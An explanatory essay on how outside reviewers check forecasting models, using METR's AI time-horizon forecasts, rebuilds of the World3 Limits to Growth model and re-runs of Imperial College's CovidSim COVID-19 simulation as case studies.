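# Red-teaming, commissioned reviews and independent reimplementation of forecasting models

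## What outside review of a forecasting model can check

A forecasting model is a set of calculations that uses what its makers know about the past to estimate the future. Epidemiologists build such models to project deaths, transport ministries to project passenger numbers, and AI researchers to estimate when machines will be able to do a given kind of work. Modelers make dozens of choices, many of which they could have made differently, and most readers see only the result. In an outside review, other people test the work. They may rerun the program, write a new one from the published description, write a critique for a fee, claim a prize for each mistake they find, or run a joint study with the modelers they disagree with.

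Several of these arrangements are good at catching arithmetic and programming errors. It is less clear which of them can expose a model whose makers, perhaps without noticing, settled open questions in favour of the answer they wanted.

### The parts of a model

Forecasts of how soon AI systems will do long tasks often start from measurements by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which the system should succeed half the time. Kwa and colleagues found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They extended the trend and expected AI to be able to complete month-long software tasks at some point between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

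The data in this model are AI systems' passes and failures on a set of tasks, and the times people took to do the same tasks. Parameters are the numbers that go into the calculation, such as the doubling time. The structure is which curve the makers extend into the future and which causes they include. The code carries out the calculation, and the write-up describes it. Most readers take from the write-up only the headline result, the one number or curve they remember, such as an arrival date.

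These parts can fail separately. Code can correctly implement a poorly structured model, and a careless write-up of a sound model can omit its caveats.

### Slips, judgement calls and motivated choices

A slip is a mistake that the person who made it would admit once shown it, such as a coding bug or a wrong unit. METR corrected one in March 2026. Its curve-fitting program had mistakenly penalised steep slopes, and removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20% (METR, 2026).

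The same note describes several judgement calls, meaning parameters or structural choices that the evidence leaves open. One is METR's assumption that a system's success rate falls with task length along a logistic curve, an S-shape that predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. Real systems sometimes fail such tasks, which flattens the fitted curve. To test the effect, METR took the results of Claude Opus 4.6, then its top-scoring system, and counted every task under 15 minutes as a success. Although this could only raise the system's success rate, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Other reasonable curves lower the horizons of recent systems by up to 35%. The mix of tasks in the set has a larger effect, often changing horizons by a factor of two in either direction.

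A motivated choice is a judgement call that the model's maker based, knowingly or not, on the result they wanted. When written down, it looks the same as an honest choice.

New evidence can settle a judgement call, such as METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time the task takes a human. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and estimated the shape of the relationship from the data. The resulting estimates predicted held-out results better. Difficulty turned out to be nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so moving from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This finding counts against METR's assumption, but it does not show that making the assumption was an error.

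Modellers also distinguish verification, which checks that the code does what its description says, from validation, which checks that the model describes the world well enough for its purpose. *Verification and validation of simulation models* (Sargent, 2013) also covers checking whether the data and the underlying concept are sound. In an older tutorial, Sargent tied the accuracy a model needs to its intended use, so a model can be valid for one use and invalid for another.

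In November 2026, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures from OpenAI and Google on work inside the two companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Checking METR's code could not have revealed that gap. The gap is stronger evidence against applying METR's measurements to paid work than against the measurements themselves, since METR warns that its tasks are tidier than paid work and that an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can automate jobs.

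### What each kind of review can reach

The table lists the main arrangements. A red team, a group assigned to find faults in a piece of work, may use any of them.

| Arrangement | What the outsiders do | What they can test | What they usually leave alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-run | Run the makers' own code and inputs again | Whether the published output returns | Bugs that recur on every run, and every choice in the model |
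| Reimplementation, or rebuild | Write the model anew from its description or equations and compare outputs | The code, and gaps in the write-up | Parameters and structure, which they copy |
| Sensitivity analysis | Change inputs and see how far the output moves | The weight of each parameter, and of the structure if they vary it | Which value is right |
| Commissioned review | Write a critique, under their own names, that the makers, a funder or a user asked for and usually paid for | Any part, in practice often the parameters, structure and write-up | Code and data, if time or access is short |
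| Error bounty | Look for mistakes of a stated kind in return for a promised payment | Slips in the data, code and write-up | Judgement calls, unless the terms cover them |
| Adversarial collaboration | Carry out a joint study with people they disagree with, on a test that both sides accept in advance | The judgement calls in dispute | Assumptions that both sides share |

Sensitivity analysis varies most in quality. The common form changes one input at a time and keeps the equations fixed. Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues (2020), in *Five ways to ensure that models serve society*, ask modellers to vary everything uncertain at once, including the mathematical relationships. Even then, how widely to vary each item is another judgement call.

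### A toy forecast

Suppose that AI systems can do tasks of 1 hour today, and a forecaster wants to know when they will do tasks of 1,024 hours, about half a working year. (Real systems are well past one hour; the round start keeps the arithmetic simple.) The model is one line:

months to wait = months per doubling × log₂(target length ÷ present length)

The task length must double 10 times to grow 1,024-fold, since 2^10 = 1,024. That takes 70 months if each doubling takes 7 months, or 40 months if each takes 4.

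Now suppose the program has a bug that counts one doubling too many, so the forecaster publishes 77 months. Someone who re-runs the code also gets 77 and correctly reports that the result reproduces. Someone who rebuilds the model from the formula gets 70 and asks about the difference, and the forecaster finds the bug and admits it. But the second reviewer also used 7 months per doubling, because the description gave that figure. Only a reviewer who asks why the forecaster chose 7 instead of 4 would find the larger effect. Using 4 would shorten the forecast by 30 months, while the bug lengthened it by 7.

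The result of a sensitivity analysis could depend on the range the analyst tries. If the code is correct, doubling times from 6 to 8 months give waits of 60 to 80 months, and the forecast looks sturdy. It looks fragile if the range is 4 to 7 months, which gives waits of 40 to 70 months. The analyst might also catch the bug by setting the target to 1 hour, where the wait should be zero but the faulty program returns 7 months.

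A reviewer can't tell from the size of an effect whether it came from a mistake or a different assumption. If the forecaster had chosen a target of 2,048 hours, the wait would also have grown by one doubling, or 7 months. The model's structure can matter as much as any parameter. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting from 7 months, the wait shrinks from 70 months to about 46.

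Published estimates show a spread similar to the one between 4 and 7 months. METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January and reported a doubling time of 196 days for the trend since 2019, 131 days since 2023, and 89 days since 2024. Ten doublings at those rates take about 64, 43 and 29 months. The trend since 2019 draws on more systems, while the trend since 2024 is closer to how developers now build them. A forecaster could easily defend either start date, but the choice changes the projected time for ten doublings by almost three years.

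By the same arithmetic, most disputes over METR's method have little effect on the forecast. If the horizon doubles every 7 months, starting from a horizon 20% lower adds about 2 months to the wait, 35% lower adds about 4, and 50% lower adds 7. The largest change in the March correction was 20%, and the correction also altered the trend a little because it affected recent systems more than early ones. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous re-analysis, carried the uncertainty in the human completion times through to the results. A systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The re-analysis varied only the human times, so it provides no evidence about which start date to use.

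No one can yet check the far end of such a forecast against experience either. In May 2026 METR added a notice that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and six of the toy model's ten doublings lie beyond 16 hours. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) had already conceded that different reasonable extrapolations could give quite different trends. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

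### Evidence of motive

A reviewer can't infer a motive from a single choice. A forecaster who picks a doubling time of 4 months may want an early date or may think recent data deserve more weight, and would write down the same reason either way. The reviewer has to look at the open choices together and ask whether they mostly push the forecast in one direction, whether they change the headline result much, and whether the stated reasons are weak. A reason is weak if it would have supported the opposite choice equally well, or if the makers ignored it elsewhere in the model.

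A reviewer can quantify the lean. Suppose a reviewer suspects a model of favouring early arrival, lists nine open choices, and notes for each whether the makers' option gives an earlier date than the best alternative. If fair coin tosses had settled all nine, there would be 512 equally likely patterns. One has all nine choices favouring an early date and nine have exactly eight, so eight or more would occur in 10 cases out of 512, or about 2% of the time. This figure applies only if the reviewer named the suspected direction before counting. If a lean toward late arrival would also have counted, the chance doubles to about 4%.

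Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002) concluded in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* that error could not explain why promoters' cost estimates were too low, and that lying was the best explanation.

*Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) is a more direct study of analysts at work. It used an experiment in which 71 teams received the same data and the same question: does immigration reduce public support for welfare programmes? The organisers had asked the researchers beforehand whether immigration law should be tougher or more relaxed. Teams that favoured immigration tended to report more positive effects, and teams that opposed it more negative ones. No single decision about method made much difference, but combinations of five decisions accounted for about two-thirds of the gap. Only teams opposed to immigration used the combinations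 that gave the most negative results. There were just nine teams opposed to immigration, and the experiment could not establish whether anyone had consciously steered the analysis.

### Objections to counting directions

The coin-toss figure assumes that the choices are independent, which they rarely are. If three underlying beliefs each settle three of the nine choices, eight or more choices can favour an early date only when all three beliefs do. If each belief is a coin toss, the chance of that is one in eight. METR's March note shows how this can happen without any apparent motive. Most of the reasonable alternatives METR tried lower the 50% horizons of recent systems, which makes the published method look slanted toward high figures, but several of them correct the same feature, the flattened curve. They are therefore much weaker evidence of a slant than the same number of independent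 alternatives would be. METR also published the list of alternatives itself, and many of the same ones raise its 80% horizons.

A one-sided record can also come from selection. In *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) argued, in reply to the public works research, that the pattern would appear even if every forecast were unbiased. Authorities tend to build the projects that look cheap, and a project often looks cheap because its estimate happens to be too low. The same could hold for famous forecasts. If a hundred teams each settled nine choices by coin toss, about two of the models would lean heavily toward an early date, and newspapers might report only those two.

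Critics also search in one direction. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, re-ran Borjas and Breznau's immigration analysis, got the published numbers, and traced the result to what they called a coding error in how the study grouped researchers by academic discipline. According to *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a blog post on the dispute, the grouping left four teams alone in their categories, where they could not influence the estimate. Once those teams could influence it, the link with ideology was no longer statistically significant. The critics fitted 84 versions of the model and found no significant effect in 81. Borjas and Breznau had fitted 883 versions and found a significant effect in 88%, by a looser standard of significance. Both sides decided which versions were reasonable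 enough to include. In their reply, *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) called the claim of a coding error false and saw no reason to change their conclusions. Re-running the code could not settle whether the grouping was a mistake, as the critics hold, or a judgement call, as Borjas and Breznau do.

Finally, a lean may come from a sincere prior view. A modeller who believes, on evidence gathered elsewhere, that AI progress is speeding up will naturally prefer short doubling times, recent data and optimistic curves. Borjas and Breznau suggest a similarly innocent explanation, that researchers stop looking once they reach a result that makes sense to them. Counting directions cannot distinguish either case from that of a modeller who wanted a dramatic date. But it can establish that the model leans, which readers need to know, whatever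 the cause, when deciding how far to trust the headline result.

### Questions for each case

The same questions apply to every review, whatever its form.

- Who chose the reviewer, and who paid? A reviewer is independent to the extent that the reviewed party does not control selection, payment, access or publication.
- What could the reviewer see, and how much of it could the reviewer publish? ErnestScribbler could not test one possible bias, that stronger people attempted the harder tasks, without data that METR holds. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had the opposite difficulty. METR saw internal evidence on how far AI was speeding up the company's research, but Anthropic had the right to redact it and removed most of what METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that this had happened.
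- What did the reviewer find: slips, judgement calls, or signs that a wanted answer had settled them?
- How far did the headline result move, and which way? Direction matters even for slips. Makers who hunt for bugs only when the output disappoints them will leave in place the bugs that please them.
- Who could refuse the correction? METR accepted that its penalty term was a mistake and changed its published figures. Borjas and Breznau rejected the charge of error, and readers now have two papers that disagree about whether there was anything to correct.

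## Rebuilding the Limits to Growth model from its published equations

Between 1970 and 1972 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built World3, a computer model of the world's population, economy and environment, starting from a simpler model by the engineer Jay Forrester. They worked for the Club of Rome, a group of scientists, industrialists and officials worried about the planet's future. Their popular account, *The Limits to Growth* (1972), sold over 10 million copies. In it they warned that if growth continued unchanged, population and industry would probably suddenly decline within a hundred years.

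Outsiders have since rewritten World3 in JavaScript, Python and C++. As far as anyone has checked, the new programs produce much the same curves as the original, but this has done little to settle whether those curves are credible.

### How World3 works

World3 has five sectors: population, industry, agriculture, nonrenewable resources and pollution. Each contains stocks, such as the number of people or the area of farmland, and flows that raise or lower them, such as births and soil erosion. The program moves forward in short steps of time, and at each step it calculates

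new stock = old stock + length of step × (inflow per year − outflow per year)

If the stock is 4,000 million people, with 130 million births and 50 million deaths a year, a half-year step brings it to 4,040 million.

The science writer Brian Hayes examined the program's equations in *Computation and the Human Predicament* (American Scientist, 2012). Of about 150 equations, only 12 update stocks and 21 set flows. The rest are auxiliary equations, which carry influences from one part of the model to another. For example, about a dozen steps connect investment in services to the size of the population, by way of health care and life expectancy. A stock must change by its inflows minus its outflows, so modellers have little freedom in writing stock equations, but an auxiliary equation can take almost any form. The team also had to supply more than 400 constants, table entries and starting values.

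The standard run covers 1900 to 2100 and assumes that the relationships behind past growth continue. Resources run short in the 21st century and industry shrinks. Food and medical services decline with it, the death rate rises, and the population falls. Modellers call this pattern overshoot and collapse. Doubling the starting resources still leads to collapse, because the extra industry produces too much pollution.

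### Two and a half years without the equations

*The Limits to Growth* came out in March 1972, after a publicity campaign and with a launch at the Smithsonian Institution in Washington. Hecox (1976) recounts in *Limits to Growth Revisited* that the team thought the message too urgent to wait for the technical report containing the equations. They had promised to release the equations quickly, but took more than two and a half years to publish the report, *Dynamics of Growth in a Finite World* (1974). Until then, only a few groups of critics, working from drafts, could test the model, while most other people debated it from a summary.

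Hecox pointed out that the team never publicly explained the delay, which also left them open to the charge of revising the model to head off their critics. The model did change. According to *The World3 model revisited in Python*, the notes to a modern version of the program called PyWorld3, the model in the technical report has some different parameters and a slightly different structure from the one behind the popular book. *A New Calculation of Global Trends* (Warm, 2026), a guest post on a blog about collapse, puts the peak of industrial production at 2010 in the popular book and at about 2018 in the technical report. If Warm read the charts correctly, the projected peak moved by about eight years before most outsiders had seen the equations.

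The differences between the 1972 model and the published equations are poor evidence that the team was dodging criticism, because ordinary improvements would leave the same differences. But anyone who starts from the published equations rebuilds a later model than the one that made the news. An error in the 1972 version could have disappeared before most outsiders had a chance to look for it.

### The Sussex critique

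The Science Policy Research Unit at the University of Sussex did get early access. It invited Dennis and Donella Meadows, who had co-written the book, to visit in July 1972. MacNeil writes in *Modelling innovation as toxic (techno-economic) positivity* (2025) that the visitors handed over technical reports and that Dennis Meadows left thinking his hosts generally agreed with him. Within a year, 13 Sussex researchers had published a book of criticism, which soon appeared abroad as *Models of Doom* (1973).

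Their most important change was to let technology keep improving. With continuing technical progress in farming, food production did not reach its physical limits before 2100, when the model stops. With progress in every sector, the collapse was postponed indefinitely.

The MIT team answered in 24 pages printed in the same volume. They found it unsurprising that exponential growth could continue once the critics had added technologies that also grew exponentially. As they explained more fully in 2004, the original model already included better medicine, birth control and farming, and the discovery of new resources. But users had to switch on recycling and pollution control at a chosen date, because the team did not believe that the world would adopt them unprompted.

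Both sides therefore knew what the program did, but disagreed about whether it should assume that progress happens automatically. The Sussex runs showed that the headline result depended on this judgement call. The disputes in MacNeil's history are all about data and assumptions like this one, not coding errors.

The Sussex group replaced one set of convenient assumptions with another. They thought it reasonable to expect a breakthrough in fusion power within 30 years, which would supply almost unlimited cheap energy, and they admitted that some of their changes might look over-optimistic. MacNeil, a declared opponent of endless growth, calls their attitude "toxic positivity", but a reader can reject that label and still see that their assumptions leaned toward optimism.

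### Translations of the printed program

The technical report included the program, written in DYNAMO, a language that programmers at MIT had developed for models of this kind. Hayes translated it line by line into JavaScript. He also had to work out the order of the calculations, which the listing does not give, because DYNAMO sorts the equations automatically and JavaScript runs them in the order they are written. Hayes put the result online, but his article includes no measure of how closely its curves match the printed ones.

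In 2021, Charles Vanwynsberghe released PyWorld3, a Python version of the model. Its notes show the standard run and report that the output "compares well with the original print". In *Uncertainty analysis of the Limits to Growth model* (2019), Heath, Stappenbelt and Ros rewrote the program in C++, laid its standard run over the curves in the technical report, and judged the match good enough for their purpose. They blamed the remaining differences mainly on the poor quality of the printed charts.

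So these comparisons were made by eye. The printed charts were too blurry for a much finer comparison, and nobody would have noticed a mistake that moved a curve by less than the blur. The three versions are also less independent than they look, because all of them are based on the 1974 report. If its listing contained a wrong constant, each translator would probably have copied it.

The agreement between the reimplementation and the original removes the suspicion, at least for the 1974 version, that the curves came from a large programming error or from unpublished equations. It gives no further support to the forecast, because a translator copies the model's assumptions along with its code. Hayes was no more confident in the model's predictions afterward than before.

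In 1972, engineers at Eindhoven University of Technology began a long study of World3. They aimed to understand the model, which is harder than reproducing its curves. In *Guidelines and Tools for Understanding Dynamic Models*, Thissen writes that people understand a model when they can correctly answer three kinds of question without running it: what will happen under a given assumption, under what conditions a given behaviour will appear, and why the model behaves as it does. A programmer could reproduce every curve in the book without being able to answer any of these questions.

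### Adding or multiplying

Rebuilding a model can still reveal choices that other tests miss. In World3, life expectancy depends on food, health services, pollution and crowding. Hayes noticed that the modellers could have added these four influences or multiplied them, and that the results can differ dramatically. The modellers chose to multiply them, then limited the result to between 20 and 80 years.

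Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the four accounts for 15 years of a life expectancy of 60. If the health services variable falls to zero, adding leaves 45 years, while multiplying gives zero, which World3's lower limit would raise to 20. That 25-year difference would change the death rate and therefore the population curve.

Hayes's point was that the program is full of such decisions. He did not argue that multiplying was wrong, and he reported no runs with the alternative, so the effect on the standard run is unknown. Someone rebuilding the model has to write this choice into the code, but someone who only adjusts the inputs will not come across it, because no constant controls it.

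### Three changes of 10%

The most damaging test of the model's parameter values was *Parameter sensitivity of the limits to growth world model* (Vermeulen and de Jongh, 1976). According to Heath and colleagues, Vermeulen and de Jongh changed three industrial parameters by 10% each from 1975 onward, and the simulated population no longer collapsed. The parameters were how much capital industry needs per unit of output, how long that capital lasts, and what share of output people consume.

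Simple arithmetic shows how such small changes can matter. Take round numbers (chosen for illustration). Industry needs 3 dollars of capital for each dollar of yearly output. Of that output, 40% goes to consumption, 25% to other uses and 35% to new capital, and capital lasts 14 years. Then

growth of capital = 0.35 ÷ 3 − 1 ÷ 14 ≈ 4.5% a year

If the capital requirement rises to 3.3 dollars, consumption rises to 44%, and the lifetime falls to 12.6 years, new capital gets 31% of output. Growth then falls to 0.31 ÷ 3.3 − 1 ÷ 12.6, or about 1.5% a year, and industry doubles every 48 years instead of every 16. Because growth is the small difference between two larger numbers, investment and wear, modest errors in either can change it severalfold.

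The MIT team had presented collapse as very hard to avoid. In their tests, outcomes stayed close to the standard run unless they made drastic changes, such as limiting families to two children and limiting investment to replacing worn-out capital. If three adjustments of 10% are enough to prevent collapse, the case for drastic measures is much weaker, and the data available in 1972 could not have determined the parameters that precisely. A defender of the book could still welcome this result, since the team had themselves recommended that the world stop adding to its capital.

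*Modelling Complexity for Policy* (2013) draws a harsher conclusion from the same study, that the team had to "tune" sensitive parameters to get the results they published. Sensitivity alone does not establish that they tuned toward a collapse. Modellers also adjust parameters to match history, and the MIT side defended its numbers by pointing to such a match. According to Creative Computing (1976), a Dr. Meadows told critics that the model fitted the actual trends from 1900 to 1970. That defence is weak because growth was fairly steady in those decades, and many sets of parameters would reproduce it but give different projections for later years.

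### A million random runs

Heath and colleagues used Monte Carlo analysis to test how far errors in all the inputs together could move the output. They gave each parameter a range of likely values, based where possible on the data in the technical report, and ran the model a million times, each time drawing a new random value for every parameter.

The middle 90% of runs covered a range of 3.76 billion people by 2030, in a model whose standard run peaks at about 7 billion. Estimates of pollution were far less certain. However, over 95% of the runs produced nearly the same pattern of rise and fall. In a sample of 100 runs that the team plotted, only two had a population that rose slowly throughout.

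This result seems to contradict Vermeulen and de Jongh's because the two studies tested different things. Heath and colleagues assumed that errors in different parameters were unrelated, and held each value fixed for the whole run. If each of the three industrial parameters had a standard deviation of 10%, all three would be off by at least 10% in the direction that slows growth in only about one run in 250. So a random search will seldom find a combination that a critic can find on purpose. Such combinations would be more common if one outlook had shaped all three estimates.

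Where data were scarce, Heath and colleagues based the ranges on a standard deviation of between 5% and 20%, depending on how many sources the original team had used. They called these figures "essentially arbitrary".

A larger limitation is that all million runs used the same equations. Every run multiplied the influences on life expectancy, and none had a separate stock of renewable resources. World3's nonrenewable stock can only shrink, and Heath and colleagues acknowledged that omitting a renewable stock makes some kind of collapse nearly certain. They also acknowledged that errors in structure could be larger than errors in parameters. The stable shape is therefore a finding about World3's equations rather than independent evidence that the world will follow the same path.

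### Refitting the model to later data

Researchers can also check the forecast against fifty years of new data. Heath and colleagues found that food and industrial output per person were close to the standard run, and world population was about 11% above it. Birth and death rates were both lower than the model predicted, and these errors partly cancelled, so the population figure makes the model look more accurate than it was. Far more of the world's resources remained than in the standard run. This error matters because dwindling resources cause industry to decline in World3.

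Nebel, Kling and colleagues, in *Recalibration of limits to growth* (2023), tried to improve the fit. They updated PyWorld3 to the version of World3 that its creators published in the 2000s, and selected 35 parameters for possible adjustment. An algorithm changed these one at a time, kept the values that best matched eight sets of world data, and repeated the search. The overall error fell by 18%.

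The collapse remained, and a shortage of resources still caused it. Food production peaked higher and a few years later than in the standard run, industry peaked higher but earlier, and pollution peaked about 50 years later. The paper is inconsistent about whether the new pollution peak is higher or lower. Nebel and colleagues dated the collapse to between 2024 and 2030, but warned that the timing of the peak was unreliable.

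Some of the fitted values are hard to believe. The fraction of potential workers in the labour force rose from 0.75 to 1.02, though it cannot exceed 1. The delay before persistent pollution takes effect rose from 20 years to 116, perhaps because the team used carbon dioxide to represent all pollutants. Optimising only for a closer match can produce impossible values if they compensate for errors elsewhere. The fit to human welfare also got worse.

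The data also don't clearly show which collapse to expect. Nebel and colleagues scored the standard run, in which resources run out, at 0.33 on their measure of error, and the run with doubled resources, in which pollution causes the collapse, at 0.35. Earlier comparisons also disagreed. Turner twice found the standard run closest to history, whereas Herrington (2021) favoured the doubled-resources run and one with very rapid technical progress.

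In January 2026 Warm entered the recalibrated values into the published code and got the same graphs. They showed industrial output slumping by 2025, which had not happened. Warm blamed economic data distorted by the COVID-19 pandemic, then adjusted only the starting stock of resources until the model's industrial output matched motor vehicle production. The best value was 1.55 on the model's scale, up from 1.3, which delayed the downturn. Warm conceded that three different values for the stock fitted the vehicle data, and that data for 2026 to 2028 would be needed to choose between them.

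*Exploring the Viability of the Updated World3 Model for Examining the Impact* (2025) adds variables to World3 for the growth of data centres and their pollution. The simulated world changed as the researchers expected, and they concluded that the model was suitable for studying the environmental effects of AI. This test is easy to pass, because adding an equation in which data centres cause pollution should raise simulated pollution whether or not the rest of the model resembles the world.

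### Shapes and dates

*The Limits to Growth* said in 1972 that its graphs were not exact predictions for any particular year and showed only the system's tendencies, or "behaviour modes". On this view, a missed date or an 11% error in population hardly matters, because the important result is that growth overshoots and then collapses. Even William Page, one of the Sussex critics, accepted that the team was showing what could follow if trends continued and was not trying to predict the future.

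Hayes was not persuaded. The same book stated bluntly that on present trends the world would reach the limits to growth within a hundred years. Forrester, who defended his own world model in the same terms, told a congressional committee that slowing investment in industry and food production would be a way to restrain population. Advice of that kind needs more than a tendency to support it, because an official deciding whether to hold back food production would want to know roughly when to expect the collapse and how sure the modellers were.

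The defence also makes the forecast very hard to test. If only the shape matters, each year without a collapse can lead to a new fit with a later peak, as happened between 2023 and 2026. Heath and colleagues admitted that the only way to begin validating the standard run is to watch a collapse happen, by which time it would be too late to prevent it.

Modellers can now test whether the shape stays the same when the model's structure changes, and the evidence is mixed. Heath and colleagues point to a separate energy model with a fast-growing renewable sector, in which total energy production still turned sharply down after 2060. Earth4All, a new world model for the book's fiftieth anniversary, includes separate regions, social inequality and a fuller treatment of climate change. But Nebel and colleagues report that its developers no longer focus on scenarios in which the main variables fall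 steeply. In their pessimistic scenario, social tensions grow and well-being declines over time.

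## Re-running and re-coding the Imperial College COVID-19 simulation

On 16 March 2020 a team at Imperial College London, led by the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson, published projections of the effects of COVID-19 on Great Britain and the United States. Ten days later the UK was in lockdown, and newspapers credited or blamed the team's computer simulation, CovidSim. Critics could inspect code for CovidSim by the end of April, whereas critics of World3 had waited more than two years for its equations. However, the released code was a reworked version of the program that had produced the March figures.

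Scientists who ran the reworked program got nearly the same figures as the original. They also found that the projections depended heavily on a few inputs. Most early critics had overlooked these inputs and focused on the programming.

### The half-million figure

Ferguson described how CovidSim works in a 2023 witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. The program divides a map into one-kilometre squares and fills them with simulated people to match census data. Each person is assigned a household and a school, university or workplace. When an infected person meets an uninfected one, the program uses a random draw to determine whether the virus passes on. The team had adapted the program from older code for influenza pandemics.

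The two inputs that matter most here are the basic reproduction number (R0), which is the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune, and the infection fatality ratio, which is the share of infected people who die. In *Report 9*, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) set R0 at 2.4 and the fatality ratio at 0.9%. They projected that if nobody took any precautions, which they thought unlikely, 81% of people would catch the virus and about 510,000 would die in Great Britain.

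Anyone can roughly check that figure without the program:

deaths = population × share infected × infection fatality ratio

65 million × 0.81 × 0.009 ≈ 474,000

The share infected can also be calculated without a large simulation. In the simplest textbook model, where everyone mixes evenly, the share z that eventually catches the disease satisfies z = 1 − e^(−R0 × z). With R0 at 2.4, z is 88%, which gives about 514,000 deaths. A hidden programming error is therefore unlikely to have produced the half-million figure.

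The team needed the program to compare policies because it represents homes, schools and workplaces separately. An error could more easily have escaped notice in these comparisons. The best set of milder measures they simulated was to isolate the sick, quarantine their households and keep people over 70 apart from others. It halved projected deaths to about 250,000 but still required eight times as many critical care beds as the country could provide. The team concluded that the only viable strategy was suppression, which means cutting contact until each case causes fewer than one other on average.

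They had reached this conclusion only in the previous few days. The advice changed because experience in Italy and the UK had led them to double an input, their estimate of the demand for critical care.

The inputs were also very uncertain. Raising R0 from 2.0 to 2.6 increased projected deaths from 410,000 to 550,000. The team's 95% interval for the fatality ratio was 0.4% to 1.4%, and scaling deaths in proportion to the ratio gives roughly 230,000 to 790,000.

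### Complaints about the code

According to The Spectator Australia, Ferguson did not release the program at first because it was largely undocumented and would make little sense to outsiders. The team had developed it over more than 13 years, and it was about 15,000 lines long, reportedly in a single file. Microsoft and GitHub helped them tidy it and split it up for release. Few people outside Imperial had shown much interest in reviewing such code. Jones (2020), in *Accuracy of COVID modeling code*, a 6 May message to a software safety mailing list, reported little luck in finding reviewers for the earlier models.

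That changed within days, when a pseudonymous reviewer, "Sue Denim", who claimed to have been a senior engineer at Google, pointed out that the program could give different results from the same starting point. Daily Friend's *Why the secrecy* (2020) quoted her verdict that this made the code "unusable for scientific purposes". Boland and Zolfagharifard (2020) reported similar complaints in the Sunday Telegraph, in *Modelling behind lockdown was an unreliable buggy mess, claim experts*. Two executives of the software company WANdisco wrote alongside them that the model appeared to be based on Fortran, an old programming language, although it was actually written in C.

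Michael Wooldridge, head of computer science at Oxford, assessed the complaints about the code in an article for Communications of the ACM. He considered the shortage of explanatory comments, the choice of programming language and the sprawling structure superficial, because they concern how software looks rather than what it does. He thought it a more fundamental problem that the program could produce different results from the same starting point.

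A simulation of this kind takes its random numbers from a formula. The user supplies a starting value, called a seed, and the same seed should produce the same numbers and hence the same epidemic. CovidSim runs with the same seed sometimes differed, partly because several processors assigned people to schools and workplaces at the same time, and the result could depend on which finished first. Researchers at the University of Edinburgh also reported that the results were "quite different" if a second run reused the file of social connections saved by the first, and a developer supplied a fix.

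Variation between runs matters more for some results than for others. In *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019* (2020), Rice, Wynne and colleagues in the Edinburgh group measured how much results differed between runs that used different random numbers. Total deaths varied by around 5%, and the date of the peak by about five days. A five-day shift can look alarming partway through an epidemic. If cases are doubling every three days, it changes the count on a given date more than threefold, even though the two runs end with nearly the same number of deaths.

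The usual defence was that modellers average over many runs, so an unrepeatable run is just one more random draw. That is correct if the differences between runs are purely random, but averaging does not remove an error that pushes every run the same way. Ferguson's team also had not averaged in March, and each figure in Report 9 came from a single run. If the 5% is a standard deviation, a single run would typically have missed the long-run average by about 25,000 deaths out of 510,000, and an average of ten runs by about 8,000. Both errors are small compared with the uncertainty in the fatality ratio.

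The critics still had a point about verification. If results vary anyway, a programmer who changes a line of code and gets a new result cannot easily tell whether the change caused it. John Carmack, a video game developer who helped clean up the program, found bugs, though generally in parts that the simulation was not using. He thought the code did better in automated checks than much modern software.

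Ferguson responded to complaints about the engineering by saying that there had been no time and that delay would have led to more deaths. This is a good reason for not rewriting the program in March 2020, but it does less to justify the state of code that the team had been using for over a decade.

### The Cambridge certificate

Stephen Eglen, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge, co-founded CODECHECK, a project whose reviewers run the programs behind scientific papers. On 29 May 2020 CODECHECK (2020) issued a certificate for Report 9. Cambridge's Department of Applied Mathematics and Theoretical Physics reported that Eglen had re-run all the simulations on a Cambridge supercomputer with a colleague's help.

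Eglen first compared his output files with those Ferguson had generated using the same public program. They were identical, which showed that the program's results no longer depended on whose computer it ran on. He then compared his results with the figures published in March. Imperial College London's *Codecheck confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results* quotes his finding that the differences were mostly under 5%. They arose because the reworked program gave repeatable results and used slightly different population data, and because Eglen averaged ten runs where Report 9 had used one.

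Eglen used Ferguson's inputs, scripts for summarising the output and spreadsheet for the final tables, so the re-run would have reproduced any mistake in them. The University of Cambridge stated that Eglen had not reviewed the epidemiology.

### Was it the same program?

Horner and Symons (2020), in *Software engineering standards for epidemiological models*, objected that nobody could tell from the public archive exactly which code had produced Report 9. They added that Eglen's match was not evidence that the program was correct. They found that the public version fell well short of the standards for aircraft and car software. It had no public specification or test plan, it hardly checked its inputs for implausible values, and about half of it was extremely complex. Horner and Symons argued that software written without such standards typically has at least ten times as many errors as software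 that follows them. Their argument gives a reason to expect bugs in CovidSim but does not identify which figures are unreliable.

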